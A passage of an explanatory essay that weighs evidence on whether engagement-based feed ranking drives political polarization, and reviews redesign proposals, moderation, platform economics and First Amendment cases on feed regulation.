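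People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

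The researchers attribute their results to the algorithm changing whom people follow. X's algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts it had led them to, so they still saw much of the same material in chronological order. If Facebook works in a similar way, the null result of 2020 shows only that removing an algorithm doesn't quickly undo its influence.

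The two groups may have differed in other ways, since the people on time-ordered feeds had deliberately chosen them. Affective polarization didn't change in either direction, which is a larger problem for Motyl. The X study is good evidence that a ranking system can change political opinions, but not that ranking makes people dislike their opponents more or that engagement was the reason for the conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues say such effects can depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. They also note that another experiment on X, which moved hostile posts up or down the feed, did affect affective polarization, so the measure can respond to ranking.

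In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, puts the effect of the 2020 ranking changes at less than 0.03 SD. Affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years. Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media is probably 10 or 20 times what those experiments would measure, because they were short, did not change the feeds of participants' friends and family, and came after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. The total would then be at most 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or roughly a quarter to a half of the increase.

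Cunningham also says that the experiments are consistent with social media having caused the entire increase, though on these figures that would take a multiplier of about 37. He concludes that social media probably doesn't account for most of it. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan argument, and other countries with social media haven't had a similar increase. His multipliers are rough guesses, and they cover social media as a whole, including effects unrelated to ranking.

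### Would it happen without engagement-based ranking?

Perhaps people would sort themselves into hostile camps on any platform that let them follow and repost each other. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) makes the best case for this. It describes a simulation in which large language models play the users of a very simple platform, where they can post, repost and follow each other. Partisan echo chambers formed, a small number of accounts gained most of the influence, and the more extreme voices got extra attention. Giving the simulated users a time-ordered feed didn't solve these problems.

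When a user reposts an angry partisan message, that user's followers come across its author. Those who agree with the author start following them, so the author's next message starts with a larger audience. Repeated many times, this sorts the network by party and gives the loudest accounts the most reach, without any prediction of what users will react to.

Simulated users are weak evidence about real ones. Language models are trained on text that includes years of posts from ranked platforms, so they may reproduce habits that engagement-based ranking helped to create. The results can also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses an echo-chamber simulation as a test case, in which 100 artificial users with fixed opinions discuss AI regulation while the researchers vary settings such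 as feed length, the users' memory and how far they start out among like-minded users. *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024) found, in a different simulation, that recommending posts according to users' preferences encouraged separate clusters with little contact between them.

Still, the explanation fits some of the evidence from real people. In Milli and colleagues' study, most political tweets were angry even in time-ordered feeds, which Twitter's algorithm had not ranked. On X, after users switched the algorithm off, the accounts they followed continued to shape their feeds. These findings make it harder to argue that most of the hostility comes from ranking, but they don't contradict claim 1, because ranking can amplify hostility that is already there.

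Motyl's broader argument is about design, which includes following and reposting. A company chooses whether to have a repost button, how far a post can travel through it and which accounts to suggest to new users. If the simulation is right, replacing engagement-based ranking with chronological order would fix less than reformers hope, but other design changes might still help.

This defence works only if Motyl names the feature responsible. If every button on a platform counts as design, almost any harm there is a design harm, and no experiment could count against him. Reposting is specific enough to test, and the 2020 researchers tested it on Facebook users. People whose feeds had no reshared posts saw far less untrustworthy news, but three months later they disliked their political opponents as much as before.

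## What would he change, and would it work better than moderation?

Motyl's most detailed proposals are in *Better Feeds*, a joint report he signed with Iyer, Narayanan and others. The group rejects the remedy that critics of ranking most often suggest, a return to chronological feeds. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, which benefits spammers, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that it can also expose users to more abuse and untrustworthy material. The group says making people choose between today's feeds and chronological ones is a "false choice", because a platform can personalise a feed without maximising engagement.

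They want platforms to rank for *long-term user value*. Slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) define this as outcomes that match users' "deliberate, forward-looking preferences and aspirations".

*Better Feeds* contains three sets of rules. The first would require platforms to publish the data and weights behind their rankings, how they measure long-term value, and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. Those team metrics are relevant to Motyl's story about Reels, because if outsiders could see that a team's targets covered only comments and viewing time, they would know why it might refuse a safety feature.

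The second set covers choices and defaults. Platforms would have to offer several ranking systems, at least one built for long-term value, and honour users' requests to see or block particular kinds of post. Minors would get the long-term version automatically. A platform that knew too little about what minors value would have to give them a non-personalised feed.

The third proposal calls for long experiments. Many platforms already keep a *holdout group*, users whom the company exempts from design changes so that it can compare them with everyone else. Under the proposal, platforms would run these comparisons continuously for at least 12 months, with independent audits and published results. Twelve months may not be enough, because in the internal Meta experiments that Motyl cites, the benefits of protecting users took about two years to appear.

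### Adding a question to the score

Platforms can already predict how users would answer a question about a post, as Facebook did with its "bad for the world" survey. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher who also signed *Better Feeds*, told Hendrix that this uses the same technology as predicting a click (*Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024).

The two invented posts about a bus timetable show what the extra signal can do. On engagement alone, the calm post scored 0.55 and the outraged one 1.71. Suppose the system also predicts a 60% chance that this user would call the calm post worth their time, against 20% for the outraged one. If *w* is the weight of that answer, the calm post wins when

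0.55 + 0.6*w* > 1.71 + 0.2*w*, which means *w* > 2.9.

| Post | Engagement only | With *w* = 2 | With *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.55 | 1.75 | 2.95 |
| Outraged | 1.71 | 2.11 | 2.51 |

A weight of 2.9 is small compared with the 15 points for a comment, but it is enough to keep the outraged post from ranking first because the predicted chances of a "yes" are much larger than the chances of a comment. At a weight of 2, the outraged post still ranks first even though the platform is using surveys.

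A common defence of current feeds is that they already consider more than engagement. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, point out in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that Facebook and YouTube already use survey answers, and that Instagram refuses to recommend some sensationalist posts however much engagement they get. Iyer replies that engagement still dominates the formula. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the formula's weights, which is a good argument for publishing them.

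Asking people what they want also has limits. Stray says that only 1% or 2% of users touch the controls platforms give them, so most people will get the default. More people use a small X on each post that hides it and counts as a complaint. Arcamona and colleagues also worry that giving users more control could fragment what people see. Milli and colleagues found some evidence for this when they built a feed from their Twitter participants' stated preferences. It contained less anger and hostility but also showed signs of an echo chamber.

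One response is *bridging*, which favours posts that people on opposing sides both find worthwhile. Stray argues that an article both Republicans and Democrats rate well is probably better for society than one that only half of them love. That may be true, but it is a value judgement, and a user who asked for something else might reasonably object.

### The Neely Center's design code

The Neely Center's code, released in 2023, covers more of the product than the ranking formula. Iyer has been its main public advocate. Motyl's advisory role there doesn't make him the code's author. Of its nine recommendations, Iyer described the main ones to Hendrix (2023), in *A Design Code for Big Tech*:

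- Rank for quality instead of engagement, especially in important conversations.
- Let users say what they do and don't want, even when their clicks suggest otherwise.
- Limit how much any one account can do, so that small groups can't dominate.
- Make accounts private by default, above all for minors.
- Publish the results of product experiments.

He also wanted to keep the gains from the British children's code, which got some platforms to cut back on autoplay and endless scrolling. For age checks, he preferred having phones notify every app when the user is a child, so that apps don't have to estimate anyone's age.

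Limits on accounts are probably the clearest case of design in the strict sense. The Minnesota House's *Preventing Unwanted Experiences*, a set of slides on a 2024 bill, attributes many cases of fraud and manipulation to unwanted contact from strangers. According to the slides, loose privacy settings and high limits make this contact easier. A cap on how many strangers a new account can message works in any language and doesn't require anyone to read the messages.

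The Minnesota bill took its privacy defaults, limits on new users and ranking by "expressed preferences" from the design code, according to USC Marshall's *Neely Center Efforts Turn Design Codes into Policy*. The Psychology of Technology Institute describes the law that Minnesota then passed as a disclosure law, which requires platforms to reveal their user experiments and how their algorithms decide what people see. The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors are the first regulatory framework to separate engagement signals from what users explicitly ask for, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

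The Neely Center takes no position on whether governments should impose the code, which it calls "content agnostic." That description fits a messaging cap better than it fits ranking for quality, because someone has to decide what quality is. Iyer says users should decide, but he admits that there is no established best practice for measuring users' perceptions of quality.

### Is moderation a dead end?

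Iyer makes two main arguments against relying on moderation, the first of which is about scale. He borrows the journalist Maria Ressa's comparison of moderation to scooping a glass of water from a dirty stream, cleaning it and pouring it back. In *To Evaluate Meta's Shift*, he cites an estimate that fact-checkers completed only 302 checks in the United States in January 2020, for a service with hundreds of millions of users there. He doubts that many of those checks came quickly enough to matter.

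His second argument is that people agree platforms should protect users from harmful posts but disagree about which posts those are, so whoever decides will look biased to somebody. Iyer thinks that mistakes and rules about speech have also helped influencers who tell young men that they are being censored. He still considers moderation essential for a limited set of harms.

One check can cover a claim that appears in thousands of posts, so the number 302 is less damning than it looks. There is also good evidence that stricter moderation can work. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) studied a 2022 change in Google's app store rules that required stricter removal of violent threats and misinformation. He compared three similar "alt-tech" platforms with different exposure to the rules, using over 28 million posts from 62,000 users. Threatening posts fell sharply on the exposed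 platforms and stayed down, particularly among high-risk users.

Moderation may also have failed partly because companies underfunded it. Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 practitioners and, in *Content Moderation Futures*, blames chronic underinvestment and exploitative labour practices as well as scale. This is closer to Motyl's complaint about the dismissal of trust and safety staff.

Meta's changes of January 2025 showed the difference between Motyl and Iyer. The company was replacing fact-checkers with community notes, which users write, and would now wait for users' reports before acting on things like bullying and self-harm. The second change worried Béjar more than the loss of fact-checking, according to Fortune (2025). Meta also changed its ranking. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation* quotes the company's plan to treat political posts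 "more like any other content" and to recommend more of them, based on signals such as likes and views.

Iyer thought the ranking change was likely to matter most. He gave the example of Ethiopia, where Meta had reduced the reach of posts that had passed through a chain of two or more shares. Meta could do this without judging what the posts said. He feared it would undo such protections around the world. Motyl objected to the moderation cuts themselves. About two weeks later he published an interview with the psychologist Kurt Gray on how AI might moderate AI, which suggests he still thought moderation could work.

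In practice, design changes and moderation may differ less than this suggests. Futurism quotes Meta as also saying that it was "getting rid of most of these demotions", which push suspect posts down the feed. Like the pandemic team's work, a demotion needs both a moderator's judgement and a ranking system that acts on it, so a company that stops making those judgements loses the ranking protection too.

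### Tests of redesigned feeds

The largest test so far is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), in which 9,386 people installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Neither Motyl nor Iyer is an author of the study, though Stray and two co-authors also worked on *Better Feeds*.

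Two of the alternatives reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. A fourth used a language model's predictions to choose political posts that both sides would value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

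Taken together, the new feeds reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the amount it grows in two and a half years at the long-term American rate. Adding news had the largest effect (0.044 SD), followed by the feed that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042 SD). The other three effects were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

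These effects are small, and the team tested ten main outcomes, so chance could have produced one significant result at the 5% level. Social trust rose slightly, but empathy, well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence didn't measurably change. The final survey received only 3,739 responses, and 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a feed for everyone, because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and couldn't change what politicians and journalists chose to post. Iyer and Schroeder made the same argument about the 2020 experiments. It is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet.

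Awkwardly for Motyl, participants' answers to questions from the Neely index, the survey he analyses, got worse by 0.038 SD. Most of the decline came from the feeds that added news (0.068) or challenged stereotypes (0.064). The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this may be because the team had no chance to refine the feeds with users, or because news about the other side is unpleasant. A feed that makes people less hostile can also make them less happy with the platform, so a company that optimised for good experiences might reject it.

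William Brady and colleagues had more control, because Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, which summarises their 2026 paper in *Nature*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another by time. The third limited the reach of people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive posts more likely to.

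Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People using it thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share differently. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts relative to the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

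This strongly supports Motyl's claim about amplification, at least on a small platform with a left-leaning membership. It gives weaker support for choosing the redesign over a time-ordered feed, part of the "false choice" that *Better Feeds* rejects, because the time-ordered feed also exposed people to less contentious material and gave them a positive experience.

Neither experiment compared redesign with moderation. The redesigned feeds in both relied mostly on software that judged posts for qualities such as toxicity, compassion or political slant, much as an automated moderator would, but they didn't remove posts for breaking a rule. This approach may reduce time spent on a platform by less than removing posts would. Stray and colleagues' feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day, about 22 seconds, while hiding toxic posts reduced it by 1.3 minutes in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and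 colleagues' earlier experiment. The samples and methods differ too much for this to be more than a hint.

### Would platforms lose money?

Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day under the new feeds, and nobody knows why. The increase shows that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one for keeping people there.

Stray thinks engagement has some value as a signal. Ranking by it keeps users coming back over the long term, he told Hendrix, and someone who returns for years is probably getting something from the product. But he argues that adding measures of quality works better still. In 2019 Facebook ran an experiment called the Minimum Integrity Holdout, which removed those measures from some users' feeds, and those users ended up using the platform less. Iyer says that keeping the measures reduced engagement immediately, while the benefit took two years to show. The holdout is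 probably one of the experiments that Motyl and Ellingson describe.

Their article, *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners*, makes the wider business case for trust and safety work. Advertisers provide at least 90% of social media companies' revenue, and X's advertising income fell by 55% or more after Elon Musk bought it and laid off its safety experts. Global web traffic to X dropped 14% in a year. The dating company Match stopped advertising on Instagram after its adverts appeared between videos that sexualised children.

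The holdout experiments are the best of this evidence because they compared similar users. X's troubles are much harder to interpret because Musk also changed its verification system and endorsed conspiracy theories, and advertisers may have left because of him. Motyl and Ellingson cite fines of $5 billion and $1.3 billion against Meta, but those were for privacy violations, which have little to do with hateful posts or ranking.

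Users may also put up with a product they dislike. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes research by Bursztyn and colleagues finding that many people use social media partly because everyone else does. Such people can have a bad time for years without leaving, and the company loses no business. If so, the business case for Motyl's changes is strongest where users have alternatives, and the rest of his programme needs regulators.

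### When a design rule is a speech rule

Iyer compares design rules to building codes, which hold a builder responsible for flammable materials but not for everything that happens in the building. The comparison is harder to apply to a feed, because a feed is made up of other people's speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, gives the example of a teenager whose feed keeps showing posts that reinforce a negative body image. EPIC's *To Protect Kids Online, Don't Ban Them from Social Media, Regulate Design* attributes this harm to design, because the system profiles the user and serves more of the same. But the harm also depends on the content, since the same system serving endless gardening videos might keep the teenager up late but wouldn't cause an eating disorder.

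NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has made a legal version of this objection in several lawsuits, arguing that selecting and arranging posts is expression protected by the First Amendment. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated feeds that apply a company's own content standards as expressive, but did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are too.

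California's SB 976, which bans "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent, tests that open question. Judge Edward Davila upheld most of it. Fast (2025), in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*, welcomed the ruling for separating what an algorithm does from what it expresses, and Iyer concluded that governments can regulate engagement-based ranking as they regulate food and cars. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit also left most of the law standing, but it blocked the rule on hiding the number of likes from minors. The court considered that rule a restriction on content, although hiding the number is a design change that applies to every post regardless of what it says.

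California's broader design code for children did worse in court. Tech Policy Press' *The California Age Appropriate Design Code Act May Be the Most Important* recounts that a district court blocked it in September 2023. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit kept the block on a requirement that companies assess whether their products could expose children to harmful material, and sent much of the rest back to the lower court.

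Campaigners have adapted to these rulings. EPIC's *Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2026), a model bill, focuses on compulsive use, partly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Juries may be receptive, since a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a user through addictive design.

But Motyl worries about more than compulsive use. A law against endless scrolling would do little about a feed that puts the angriest political post first. A law requiring companies to favour bridging posts would require them to judge speech, so it would be harder to defend under *Moody*. Most of the rules in *Better Feeds* avoid this problem by requiring disclosure, choice and experiments while leaving companies to decide which posts are good. Companies can still challenge forced disclosure as compelled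 speech.
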